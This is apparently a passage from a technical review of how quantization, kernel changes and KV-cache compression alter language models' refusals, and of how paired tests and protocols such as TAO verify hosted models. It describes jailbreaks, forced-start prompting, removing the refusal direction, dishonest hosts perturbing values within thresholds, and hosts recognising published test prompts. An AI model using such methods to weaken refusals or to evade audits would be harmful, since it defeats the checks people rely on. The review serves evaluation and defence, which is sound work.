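Teuber and colleagues tested this property on particle-physics classifiers with 16 inputs and 40 to 160 hidden units, letting each input vary by up to three standard deviations from its mean. VeryDiff proved the property in 77 of 1,600 cases within the ten-minute limit and found counterexamples in 1,427. The leading general verifier proved it in 18. Many counterexamples were to be expected because pruning had badly damaged some of the networks. For one network with 40 hidden units, 10% of which had been pruned, VeryDiff took 300 seconds to prove the property at δ = 0.9.

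Excluding uncertain inputs is a serious weakness in a safety claim. A guarantee at δ = 0.9 does not cover a prompt that the original model refuses with a probability of 60%, and people who want harmful answers look for exactly such prompts. A network that is rarely confident also satisfies the property easily, because the property applies to few of its inputs.

### Rounding error, one operator at a time

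Changes in kernel or addition order don't alter the weights, so their effect is easier to bound, at least for a single operator. An FP32 operation has a relative rounding error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸, barring overflow and extremely small numbers. Suppose an operator adds 4,096 products, each with a magnitude of 0.01, so that their magnitudes sum to 40.96. Each product goes through at most 4,096 rounding steps, one for its multiplication and the rest for additions. The total error is at most about 4,096 × 6 × 10⁻⁸ × 40.96, or 0.01, whatever order the kernel uses.

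That bound is as large as one whole product, but the real error is usually far smaller. Some steps round up and others down, so if their errors are roughly independent, the total error grows with the square root of the number of steps. For 4,096 steps, this alone makes the typical error 64 times smaller than the bound. In BF16, where one operation can be off by 1 part in 256, the worst-case bound would be at least 16 times the sum of all the magnitudes. Kernels for 16-bit models usually keep the running total in FP32 for this reason.

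The gap between error bounds and actual errors widens with network depth. Take a layer in which each unit adds 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. If every input is off by up to some amount, the output can be off by 100 × 0.1 = 10 times as much when the sign of every error matches that of its weight. With random signs, the typical growth factor is only √100 × 0.1 = 1. After ten such layers, a worst-case bound that starts at 10⁻⁷ has grown to 1,000, while the typical error is still around 10⁻⁷. The bound allows for the worst signs at every unit of every layer, but some of these may never occur together for any input. Bounds on changed weights grow in the same way, which helps explain why most attempts failed on the deepest networks in the tables.

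*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) avoids this growth by never combining the bounds of different operators. TAO is a protocol for checking that a hosting company ran the model it promised, on hardware the user doesn't control.

1. The model's owner publishes cryptographic fingerprints of the weights and the graph, along with the rounding errors that each operator normally shows on different chips.
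2. The host runs the model and commits to its result.
3. Anyone can rerun the model and challenge the result if it differs by more than the published thresholds.
4. The host and the challenger then divide the graph into parts and pick out the first part that exceeds its thresholds. They repeat this until they disagree about a single operator whose inputs they agree on.
5. A worst-case bound for that operator decides the dispute. If it is inconclusive, a small committee reruns the operator and votes according to the published thresholds.

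Yao and colleagues tested TAO on four models, including the language model Qwen3-8B, with four types of graphics chip. TAO added 0.3% to Qwen3-8B's response time. For the language models, the observed errors of single operators were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than their worst-case bounds.

They also simulated a dishonest host that alters intermediate values just enough to change the result without exceeding the limits. When only the worst-case bounds applied, up to 2.4% of these attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded. None succeeded against the thresholds based on observed errors, even when these were tripled. Errors that are harmless when random can therefore change an output when chosen deliberately.

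A developer could use the same method to check a compiled model against its original if the two graphs have corresponding operators. It would flag most quantization, because replacing the weights causes errors well beyond ordinary rounding. But the method only checks the inputs it is run on. The experiments also used FP32, while hosts usually serve language models in 16 bits. And because the thresholds come from measurements, an unusual input could exceed them even if the compiled model has no fault.

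### From pixel values to harmful requests

TAO handles a model with 8 billion weights because it checks single operators on single inputs. The equivalence proofs above cover whole regions of inputs, and their largest network has about 4 million weights, roughly 1/2,000 as many as Llama-3.1-8B. These proofs are for plain ReLU networks, whereas a language model's attention mechanism multiplies activations by one another, so a tool would need new rules to track differences through it.

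More recent work tries to reduce the computation required. *MUC-G4* (2025) describes a way to reuse a proof about the original network. The proof rules out certain combinations of unit states, and the tool checks whether they are still impossible after compression. These ruled-out combinations carry over better after quantization than after pruning, though according to the paper the overall running time may be unsatisfactory. *SimCert* (2026) offers a probabilistic certificate rather than certainty over every input.

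Faster tools would still need a defined region of inputs to check. For a 784-pixel image, a lowest and a highest value for each pixel are enough to define one. If no pixel is close to black or white, a range of ±3 grey levels contains 7⁷⁸⁴ images, and a verifier can cover them together because they fill a simple box. Even for images, the box may poorly describe the inputs people care about, since a photograph of the same digit moved slightly to the left may lie far outside it.

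Harmful requests don't form a box, meaning a set of inputs defined by a range for each number. Two prompts can share almost every word and ask for opposite things, while requests for the same dangerous instructions can use different words, another language or a fictional setting. A verifier could in principle cover a box around the numbers a language model uses to represent each token, but almost no point in that box would correspond to real text, and most rephrasings of the request would fall outside it.

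A developer could define the set as all prompts that a classifier labels harmful. The proof would then have to analyse the classifier as well as both models, and it would not cover harmful prompts that the classifier misses. Listing every possible prompt is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of just 20 tokens. A shorter list of known harmful prompts is easy to write, but the developer can then run both models on it instead of proving a bound.

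## How can a converted model be compared with its original by testing?

A developer can run the original and converted models on a list of harmful prompts and compare the two results for each prompt. This paired test works for models of any size and for every kind of transformation, and it covers parts that the proofs leave out, such as the kernels and the chat template.

### Setting up a paired test

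Both models should receive the same prompts, with the same system prompt, decoding settings and limit on reply length. Each prompt should start as the user's raw text, so that the test also covers the tokenizer and template. The converted model should be the build that users will get, run with the same engine, hardware and batching as the live service.

The two models can easily end up being tested on different questions, which makes a paired comparison impossible. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared public question-by-question results for compressed models and their originals, keeping only questions where the full prompts were identical. In some cases, the original and the compressed model had answered entirely different sets of questions, which could not be seen from their average scores.

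Two comparisons are worth making, and they may need different engines for the original model. To check whether an earlier safety evaluation still applies, the developer should run the original as it ran in that evaluation. To check whether quantization caused a change, the developer should run both models on the same engine.

A test result applies to one build and may not carry over to the next build from the same tool. Singh compared GPTQ and AWQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights. In five of eight comparisons, drawing a new sample from the same source changed which method scored higher.

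In a paired test, a flip is a prompt on which the two models' decisions differ. Churn is the share of prompts that flip. The shift is the difference between the models' overall rates, such as the share of harmful requests each refuses. Flips in opposite directions both count towards churn but cancel out in the shift.

### What accuracy hides

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, introduced flips, answers that change between right and wrong, as a measure of compression damage. They tested six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the 16-bit original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Flips exclude changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised the counts by a further 20% to 40% on multiple-choice tests.

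Random damage corrects nearly as many answers as it spoils, even though a question with four options has three wrong answers, because wrong answers change more easily. The model's confidence in them is usually lower. When Dutta and colleagues compressed Llama2-70b to 4 bits, 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones changed on the benchmark MMLU. If the original model got 600 of 1,000 questions right, those rates would change 30 right answers and 53 wrong ones. If a third of the 53 became right, the model would lose 30 right answers and gain about 18, so accuracy would fall by only 1.2 points even though 83 answers changed.

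Singh found the same pattern in a much larger set of results. Across 1,707 comparisons, the median churn was 12% and the median accuracy change was 2.2 points. Accuracy was the same in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) object in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that flips also occur without compression, so a flip count alone isn't evidence of damage. A developer first needs to know how many flips to expect from the serving software itself.

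### The noise floor

The noise floor is the number of flips that appear without any intended change to the model. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) measured it in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* for Clef-flash and Clef, two Cloudflare models with 9 and 27 billion weights. These models choose one option from a fixed list, such as which of 77 intentions a bank customer's message expresses. Blagojevich and Sunderland ran the same 2,400 decisions on three engines (Hugging Face's Transformers library, vLLM and llama.cpp), changing one thing at a time. FP8 and NVFP4 in the table are 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats.

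| Change | Flips in Clef-flash | Flips in Clef |
|---|---|---|
| Restart llama.cpp, BF16 | 0 | 0 |
| Restart vLLM, BF16 | 0 | 4 |
| Restart vLLM, FP8 | 5 | 0 |
| Restart vLLM, NVFP4 | 20 | 22 |
| Switch from Transformers to llama.cpp, BF16 | 6 | 16 |
| Switch from Transformers to vLLM, BF16 | 8 | 13 |
| Raise the batch size from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Use a different kernel for one layer type | 10 | 14 |
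| Quantize to 8 bits (Q8_0) | 21 | 25 |
| Quantize to 8 bits (FP8) | 51 | 39 |
| Quantize to 4 bits (Q4_K_M) | 139 | 84 |
| Quantize to 4 bits (NVFP4) | 139 | 136 |

The 4-bit builds changed 3.5% to 5.8% of decisions, clearly above the noise from sources other than quantization, which changed 0 to 0.92%. Q8_0 changed barely more decisions than the noisiest restart.

Blagojevich and Sunderland wrote down five predictions before analysing any quantization results, and two were wrong. They expected FP8 to change no more decisions than a restart, within statistical error, but on Clef-flash FP8 changed 51 decisions and a BF16 restart changed none. They also expected switching engines to change at least as many decisions as 8-bit quantization, but it changed fewer. In both cases they underestimated the effect of 8-bit quantization.

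They also ran the builds on all 31,275 questions in their collection. Clef's Q4_K_M build answered six fewer questions correctly than the original, a drop of 0.02 percentage points, but 1,000 of its answers had changed. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another.

Developers have to measure the floor separately for each build, and more than once. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started Clef's NVFP4 build a third time, that run differed from the second in 4 decisions and from the first in 22. Developers also can't subtract the floor from the total, because changes can cancel. Clef-flash's FP8 build on vLLM differed from BF16 on vLLM in 51 decisions, but from BF16 on Transformers in only 47, even though the engine differed too.

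These numbers come from two related models on one type of chip, and none of the tasks involved refusing a harmful request. The models also make each decision in a single step. A chat model writes many tokens, and the choice of any one could be a near-tie, so its floor may well be higher.

### A release test with 1,000 harmful requests

Suppose a developer runs both models on 1,000 harmful requests and gets these made-up results.

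| | Converted model refuses | Converted model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 930 | 30 |
| Original answers | 12 | 28 |

Of 1,000 requests, the original model refuses 960 and the converted model refuses 942. The converted model answers 30 requests that the original refused and refuses 12 that the original answered, so churn is 42/1,000, or 4.2%. The refusal rate has fallen by (30 − 12)/1,000, or 1.8 percentage points.

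McNemar's test (1947) is used to check whether the flips favour one direction more than chance would explain. It excludes the 958 prompts where the models agree. If conversion had no overall effect on refusals, each of the 42 flips would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of 30 or more going in one given direction would then be about 0.4%, and the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be about 0.8%, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

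The next step is to estimate its size. With b flips towards answering, c flips towards refusing and n prompts, the standard error of the shift is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(42 − 18²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.65 percentage points.

A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which gives about 0.7 to 2.9 points.

The developer compares the upper end of this interval, 2.9 points, with the non-inferiority margin, the largest drop declared acceptable in advance. The build fails if the margin is 2 points and passes if it is 3. With a 90% interval, a build whose true drop equals the margin has about a 5% chance of passing.

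Passing at 3 points doesn't contradict McNemar's test, because the drop is probably both real and smaller than 3 points. A result can also show no significant difference and still fail the margin. *HALT* (2026) tests a method that makes AI search agents stop searching earlier. In one of its experiments, accuracy fell by 0.9 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2.6 to a rise of 0.8. The interval includes zero, so the experiment found no clear difference, but it also extends past a 2-point fall, so the method failed a 2-point margin. A developer who treats "no significant difference" as proof of safety could pass almost any build by testing very few prompts.

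If the developer ignored the pairing and treated the two refusal rates as coming from separate sets of prompts, the interval would widen to about 0.2 to 3.4 points. The build would then fail the 3-point margin, and a test for any difference would no longer be significant at the usual 5% level. Kübler and colleagues estimate that, in accuracy tests of compressed models, ignoring the pairing typically overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. With the paired test, they could detect a drop of 0.79 points in a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

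Restarting the original and rerunning it on the same prompts gives a noise floor for the 42 flips. Suppose 4 requests flip each way in that rerun. Similar noise could explain some of the flips, but it is unlikely to explain a net loss of 18 refusals.

Publishing the two counts, 30 and 12, lets anyone recompute McNemar's test, as noted in *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of refusals by models that read images. If the number of prompts is published as well, they can also recompute the interval.

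### Choosing the margin and the number of prompts

The equivalence verdict can depend heavily on the margin. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI mathematics tutors, compared 15 pairs of test conditions. Three pairs counted as equivalent with a 5-point margin, and all 15 did with a 10-point margin. Anyone who sees the results first can choose a margin that gives the verdict they want. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) applies a 3-point margin to Q4_K_M builds and states that the margin was chosen after seeing the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends reading such results only as ruling out effects above a certain size, which seems right.

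Most published claims that a compressed model is as good as its original do not state a margin in advance. Singh audited 16 such claims from papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation, and found none that did.

For refusals, a margin in percentage points can look stricter than it is. In the example, the original answers 40 of the harmful requests, and a 3-point margin would allow the converted model to answer up to 70, an increase of 75%. A developer should also work out how many more harmful answers the margin permits. The developer can use a separate set of harmless requests, with its own margin, to check whether the converted model refuses too much.

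The margin and the churn determine how many prompts a test needs. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of passing an acceptable build, the number is approximately

n = 6.18 × churn / (margin − true shift)².

With churn of 4.2%, a 2-point margin and no true shift, the developer needs about 650 prompts. If the true shift is 1 point, the number rises to about 2,600. If it is 1.8 points, as the example suggests, the number rises to about 65,000, so a slightly larger test is unlikely to show that the build is within the margin.

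Singh uses this formula to calculate sample sizes for two-sided equivalence tests, which require the converted model to be neither much worse nor much better. Because such a test has to pass on both sides, the published sample sizes give only about a 60% chance of passing and should be nearly 40% larger. Even with this correction, MMLU needs almost three times as many questions as GPQA, a harder test, because typical churn is 14% on MMLU and 4.8% on GPQA. Singh's figures cover accuracy benchmarks, so a developer testing refusals would first need a small trial to estimate the churn.

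Kübler and colleagues suggest leaving out examples that are unlikely to flip, since they take time to run and add almost no information. This let them cut one benchmark nearly in half while keeping most of the flips. The same number of lost refusals then makes up a larger share of the remaining prompts, so the developer has to adjust the margin to match.

### When nothing flips

If the true flip rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is about 5% when p is 3/n. A developer who sees no flips in 1,000 prompts can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.3% for prompts of the same kind. Blagojevich and Sunderland use a slightly more cautious two-sided interval, which gives an upper limit of 0.15% for no flips in 2,400 decisions.

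Some statistical software wrongly reports complete certainty when no prompt flips. The bootstrap, a common method, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, so every resample has zero flips too. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, had this problem when a model refused all 100 prompts. It switched to another method, which gave an interval from 96% to 100% for the refusal rate.

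A limit on the flip rate for the whole set can be much too low for one category. If only 20 of the 1,000 prompts concern biological weapons and none of them produces a flip, the rate in that category could still be as high as about 14%.

No feasible sample covers very rare behaviours. To show that fewer than one prompt in a million flips, a tester would need to run about three million prompts and see no flips. If conversion causes a failure on one prompt in 100,000, a test of 1,000 random prompts will miss it 99% of the time.

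The models' scores can reveal changes that haven't yet flipped a token choice. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* measures these changes using total variation, which is half the sum of the sizes of the changes in every option's probability. If "Sorry" falls from 70% to 65% and "Sure" rises from 30% to 35%, total variation is 0.05. In the paper's tests of 802 compressed or otherwise altered models, the share of tokens that flipped was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. Average total variation therefore gives an estimate of how many token choices change, but not of how many refusals disappear.

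To compare how well the two models resist attacks, developers can run the same automated search on each for prompts that make it comply with harmful requests, with the same number of attempts per request. They can then compare how many requests each search succeeded on. Reusing prompts found by attacking the original would miss prompts that work only on the converted model.

### Judges and repeated replies

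When a test produces thousands of replies, another language model, called a judge, usually decides which ones count as refusals. The scoring method can affect the results more than the conversion does. *MisconceptDialogue* scored the same 2,250 tutoring dialogues with a strict text-matching rule and with a judge. The rule failed 949 dialogues that the judge passed, and the judge failed 67 that the rule passed. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting answers from one model's replies, the model's score on the mathematics set GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Both models in a paired test therefore need the same version of the same judge, with the same instructions.

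Even random judging errors can make a build fail. If the judge in the release test mislabelled 1% of replies, this would add about 19 false flips, roughly half in each direction. The estimated shift would hardly change, but the upper end of the interval would rise to just over 3 points, and the build would fail both margins.

Judge errors that affect one model more than the other are worse. If the converted model sometimes apologises before giving harmful instructions, and the judge counts any apology as a refusal, the test could miss most of the damage. People can check a paired test with fairly little effort by reading both replies for each of the 42 flips and for a random sample of the prompts where the judge found no change. The random sample can reveal real flips that the judge missed.

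Chat services usually draw tokens at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. If a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time, exactly one of two independent replies will be a refusal in 18% of cases, even without conversion. Greedy decoding avoids this variation but tests a setting that most users don't have.

A better method is to collect several replies per prompt from each model and compare the refusal rates for that prompt. The uncertainty calculation should still treat the prompt as the unit, because ten replies to one prompt provide less information than single replies to ten prompts. Small differences in refusal rates matter when users can try again. Ten attempts produce at least one answer about 10% of the time at a 99% refusal rate, and about 26% of the time at a 97% rate.

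### Testing a model that somebody else hosts

Users of a hosted model often see only its replies. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to check from those replies whether the host is serving the published weights. The user collects about ten replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts from the host, and the same number from a trusted copy of the model. The test lines up pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions where they match. If replies from the same source match noticeably more than replies from different sources, the host is probably running a different model or different settings from the trusted copy.

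In simulations with quantized and watermarked models, this test detected the change in a median of 77.4% of trials. It was much worse at telling FP16 from FP32. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used it to audit 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven of the services did not match the published weights at either precision.

A difference in text may have a harmless cause. *AgentProv* (2026) notes that hosts can add their own system prompts, which make text-comparison tests wrongly flag honest hosts as having swapped the model. It instead proposes comparing which software tools a model calls. But for a safety claim, a hidden system prompt is worth detecting, since it can change what the model refuses.

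Hosts may also send only some requests to a cheaper version. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested this with a small Qwen3 model, using a 4-bit copy in place of the 16-bit one. On prompts with many plausible replies, the test detected the 4-bit copy from a single reply 42% of the time. If the host diverts 10% of requests, each query has a 4.2% chance of detecting the substitution, so a 95% chance of detection requires about 72 queries. On prompts with few plausible replies, the test detected the copy from a single reply only 6% of the time, close to the false-alarm rate of about 5%.

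Some developers publish tests for the companies that host their models. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, describes its suite in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. The suite first checks that the host enforces the right decoding settings, because wrong settings had caused many of the poor scores users reported. It then tests image reading, long mathematical answers, tool use and programming. The full suite takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics chips each.

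The tool-use test is close to a paired test. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes how it sends a fixed set of prompts to the host, then compares the tool calls and the recorded reason each reply ended with results from Moonshot's own service. An engineer used the test to investigate tool-calling problems on vLLM. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends using model versions with updated chat templates.

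None of the checks in Kimi's suite measures refusals. A developer could add a set of harmful prompts, but a host could recognise published prompts and handle them differently. The developer could make the prompts harder to recognise by keeping some of them private and sending them at irregular times among ordinary requests.

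## What does compression do to refusals and other trained safeguards?

Researchers have tested many compressed chat models with harmful requests, and their results seem to conflict. Some builds lost most of their refusals, others lost almost none, and a few refused more often than the original model. Much of the conflict probably comes from treating builds with the same number of bits as equivalent, when two 4-bit builds of one model can behave quite differently.

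### Lost refusals behind good quality scores

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format. It used six open models with up to about 7 billion weights each, in llama.cpp's formats and the 4-bit formats AWQ and GPTQ. The safety tests included openly harmful requests, truthfulness and social bias. The quality tests included BERTScore, which measures how closely a reply resembles a reference text.

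Kadadekar looked for builds that a developer might approve on quality alone. A build was a "hidden danger" if refusals fell by at least ten points while quality fell by no more than two points or improved. Nine builds met this definition, including seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
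| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Rounding the weights raised the smallest model's BERTScore by eight points, which is odd and suggests that its replies changed in form. BERTScore may be a poor measure of quality here, but a developer who relied on it would still have approved the build.

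The size of a loss also depends on how refusals are counted. The table uses what Kadadekar calls direct refusal, while a second measure uses a language model as judge. On the second measure, no Q3_K_S build's refusal rate changed by more than 8.2 points, although the table shows a loss of 13.6 points for one of them. The largest changes for AWQ and GPTQ were above 50 points on both measures. The judged refusal rate changed by at most 2.7 points across the six Q4_K_M builds, though one of them still failed the study's overall safety checks.

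### Opposite changes in two small models

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compares three models, each with 3 to 4 billion weights, with their 4-bit versions. Kaya wrote down the main tests before collecting the data, but in a private repository rather than a public registry.

An 8-bit build of each model served as a control. These builds gave almost the same probabilities to ordinary text as the originals, but in one test their judged decisions flipped on 3% to 10% of prompts. The flips largely cancelled out, leaving net shifts of between −1.2 and +0.7 points. Kaya therefore assessed the 4-bit builds by their net shifts rather than by the number of flips.

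In the *forced start* test, Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue. This makes weakened refusal easier to detect, because the first few tokens usually determine whether a model refuses. On 562 harmful requests, the original Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 18.0% of the time and its 4-bit build 24.2%, a rise of 6.2 points. Replies changed from harmless to harmful on 68 requests and from harmful to harmless on 33. The other two models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, showed no clear change.

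Human labels gave a much larger rise for Qwen2.5-3B, of 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4). Replies stopped at 128 tokens, many just as they began to comply. Kaya labelled these as harmful, while the judge often didn't. Kaya was the only labeller, but didn't know which build had written each reply.

In the *free start* test, the models received 400 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) and began their own replies. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them, and its 4-bit build complied with 34.8%, a drop of 10.3 percentage points before rounding. The two Qwen models showed no significant change after a correction for multiple tests.

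The 4-bit Llama build also refused more harmless requests, so it wasn't simply safer. Its refusal rate on a set of harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks rose by 5.7 percentage points, though Kaya hadn't planned this comparison in advance. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) describes a similar trade-off. Of 50 quantized builds, 26 gave fewer biased answers than the original, but 20 of those also declined more questions they should have answered.

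### Reversed, shuffled and scaled rounding errors

Kaya tested whether these changes came from the particular rounding errors in each build, or whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. Kaya took the difference between the original and rounded weights and added altered versions of it to the original model.

In the earlier Q4_0 example, the rounding errors of the eight weights add up if the inputs are −1 where the error is negative and +1 elsewhere.

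| Version | Error added to each weight | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Real error | 0, −0.03, −0.04, +0.02, +0.03, −0.04, +0.03, +0.01 | +0.20 |
| Mirrored | 0, +0.03, +0.04, −0.02, −0.03, +0.04, −0.03, −0.01 | −0.20 |
| Halved | 0, −0.015, −0.02, +0.01, +0.015, −0.02, +0.015, +0.005 | +0.10 |
| Shuffled | +0.01, 0, −0.03, −0.04, +0.02, +0.03, −0.04, +0.03 | −0.02 |

The shuffled version contains the same errors as the real one, but they lose most of their effect because they no longer line up with the inputs. If a model's refusals changed in the same way under the real, mirrored and shuffled errors, the change would depend only on the size of the disturbance.

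For each model, Kaya made three shuffled versions and three with random noise of matching size. The next table shows how much compliance shifted, as measured by the judge, in the test where each model had changed.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Default 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of the six shuffled and random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |
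| AWQ, also 4-bit | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| 8-bit build | +0.7 | −1.3 |

Mirroring the error reversed the direction of both changes, although neither mirrored build differed clearly from the original on its own. When Kaya scaled the error, behaviour changed roughly in proportion. Half the error made Llama 5.8 points less compliant but hardly changed its predictions of ordinary text. These results are good evidence that the direction of each change came from the particular rounding error.

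The ten-point change in Llama's compliance after rounding doesn't show that rounding is worse than random noise, because another random disturbance could plausibly have caused a change that large. The six versions with shuffled or random errors shifted compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 5. The three shuffled versions alone averaged −4.8 points, nearly half the shift from rounding. Shuffling kept each error within its group of 64 weights, so part of the effect may depend on which groups have large errors and not on the exact position of each error.

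These results help explain why audits disagree. In Kadadekar's tests, a GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-3B refused 21 points less often, while Kaya's GPTQ build of the same model complied with jailbreaks 5.2 points less often. The tests used different prompts and different builds, and the builds probably had different rounding errors because GPTQ's errors depend on its sample text.

Both studies found only small shifts for Q4_K_M. This format uses about 5 bits per weight, compared with 4.5 for Kaya's default build, but the extra bits don't fully explain the small shifts, because another build of Qwen2.5-3B, also at 5 bits per weight, became 4.1 points more compliant. Q4_K_M also flipped the judged decision on 15.8% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 11.5% for Llama. Most of these flips cancelled out, but a user whose prompt flips from refusal to compliance still gets a harmful answer.

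### Results from other models and methods

Refusals may be more stable in larger models. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, found that Qwen3.6-27B refused about 98% of directly harmful requests at every level of quantization tested, down to about one bit per weight, though the one-bit version was a separately built model. Ferrara also found that the build labelled "4-bit" used 5.2 bits per weight and the "2-bit" build used 2.8, so audits that compare builds by label may be comparing different amounts of compression.

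The same model gave stereotyped answers to about a quarter of open-ended questions, according to an independent judge. Ferrara overstates the evidence by presenting increased bias as the main side effect of quantization. The judge's figures start at the 4-bit build, so they don't show how much of the stereotyping was already present in the original model, and they barely rise with further compression. On another bias test, however, biased answers rose from 13.5% to 23.0% between the 4-bit and 2-bit builds.

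*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found that compression affected one model's behaviours unevenly. In a 4-bit build of Qwen3-4B, compliance rose by 11.0 points for requests to deceive and by 4.3 points for a broader set of unsafe requests, while the score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test, hardly changed. With 300 prompts per test, the 4.3-point rise could easily be due to chance. An AWQ build of the same model complied with slightly fewer unsafe requests than the original.

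Earlier reviews are mixed too. Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) audited 66 quantized variants and, as Kaya reports, found that no method was consistently the safest. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites earlier work in which moderate quantization made models more resistant to jailbreaks and extreme quantization made them less resistant.

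A hosting company can also weaken refusals without changing the weights, by compressing the model's KV cache. This cache holds intermediate results, called keys and values, for every earlier token so that the model doesn't have to recompute them as it writes. The cache takes up a lot of memory in long conversations, and serving engines can shrink it by storing it in fewer bits.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) measured the share of a model's original refusals that turned into compliance after KV cache quantization. It tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights.

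| Model | Cache format | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4-bit | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4-bit | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4-bit | 90.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3-bit | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2-bit | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2-bit | 98.4% |

Mistral-7B's perplexity rose by only 3%, so a perplexity check would probably have missed its lost refusals. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity rose about 1,800-fold even with a 6-bit cache, so its failure would have been obvious. Most of these experiments simulated the compression, but Qwen2.5-7B also lost refusals in vLLM, 30.3% with one 8-bit floating-point cache format and 7.1% with another.

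This measure counts lost refusals without subtracting new ones, so ordinary noise can only raise it. But noise can't explain most of Qwen2.5-7B's losses, because the model lost only 0.2% of its refusals with a simulated 8-bit cache that used evenly spaced values.

### Why refusals change

In Kaya's tests, refusals did not simply weaken along with the model's general ability, as measured by how well it predicted ordinary text. The 4-bit format MXFP4 damaged Qwen2.5-3B's predictions more than any other working format, yet the model's forced-start compliance hardly changed. Of the three models, Llama-3.2-3B's predictions worsened least at 4 bits, but its behaviour changed most in the free-start test.

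Loss of ability matters more under extreme compression. Agnihotri and colleagues found that a 4-bit build of Qwen3-1.7B complied with unsafe requests 20.9 percentage points more often than the original, but 42% of its replies were repetitive and incoherent, compared with 3% for the original. When asked for a cruel insult, it repeated variations of "I'm not insinuating". A higher compliance rate in such a model doesn't necessarily mean it gives more useful help with harmful requests. Xu and colleagues found that Yi-1.5-9B with a 2-bit cache answered many harmful requests but also refused 85% of safe ones, up from 2%. This model seems to have lost the ability to tell the two apart.

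Another possible explanation is damage to the *refusal direction*. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in several chat models depends largely on a single direction in the activations. Researchers find this direction by subtracting a layer's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones. A model is more likely to refuse when its activations point further along this direction. If researchers remove the direction, the model stops refusing most harmful requests.

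The refusal direction changed little under AWQ and GPTQ quantization, even in builds that had lost many refusals. Kadadekar compared the directions in the original models and their quantized builds using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity stayed above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ build tested.

Compression can preserve a model's refusal direction but shrink its activations along that direction. Suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8) before and after compression, and a harmful prompt originally produces the activations (2, 1). Their projection onto the direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. If compression changes the activations to (1, 0.5), the projection falls to 1.

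Kaya found that these readings don't reliably predict behaviour either. In the default 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B, the forced-start reading fell by 0.80 and compliance rose, but with MXFP4 the reading fell by 0.61 and behaviour didn't change. In the free-start test, the default build's reading fell by 1.42 and compliance still didn't rise. A developer therefore can't replace a refusal test with a check of this direction.

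Margins explain more of the evidence. Wu and colleagues (2026), as *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes their work, propose that quantization changes a margin m to approximately

m′ = c × m + b,

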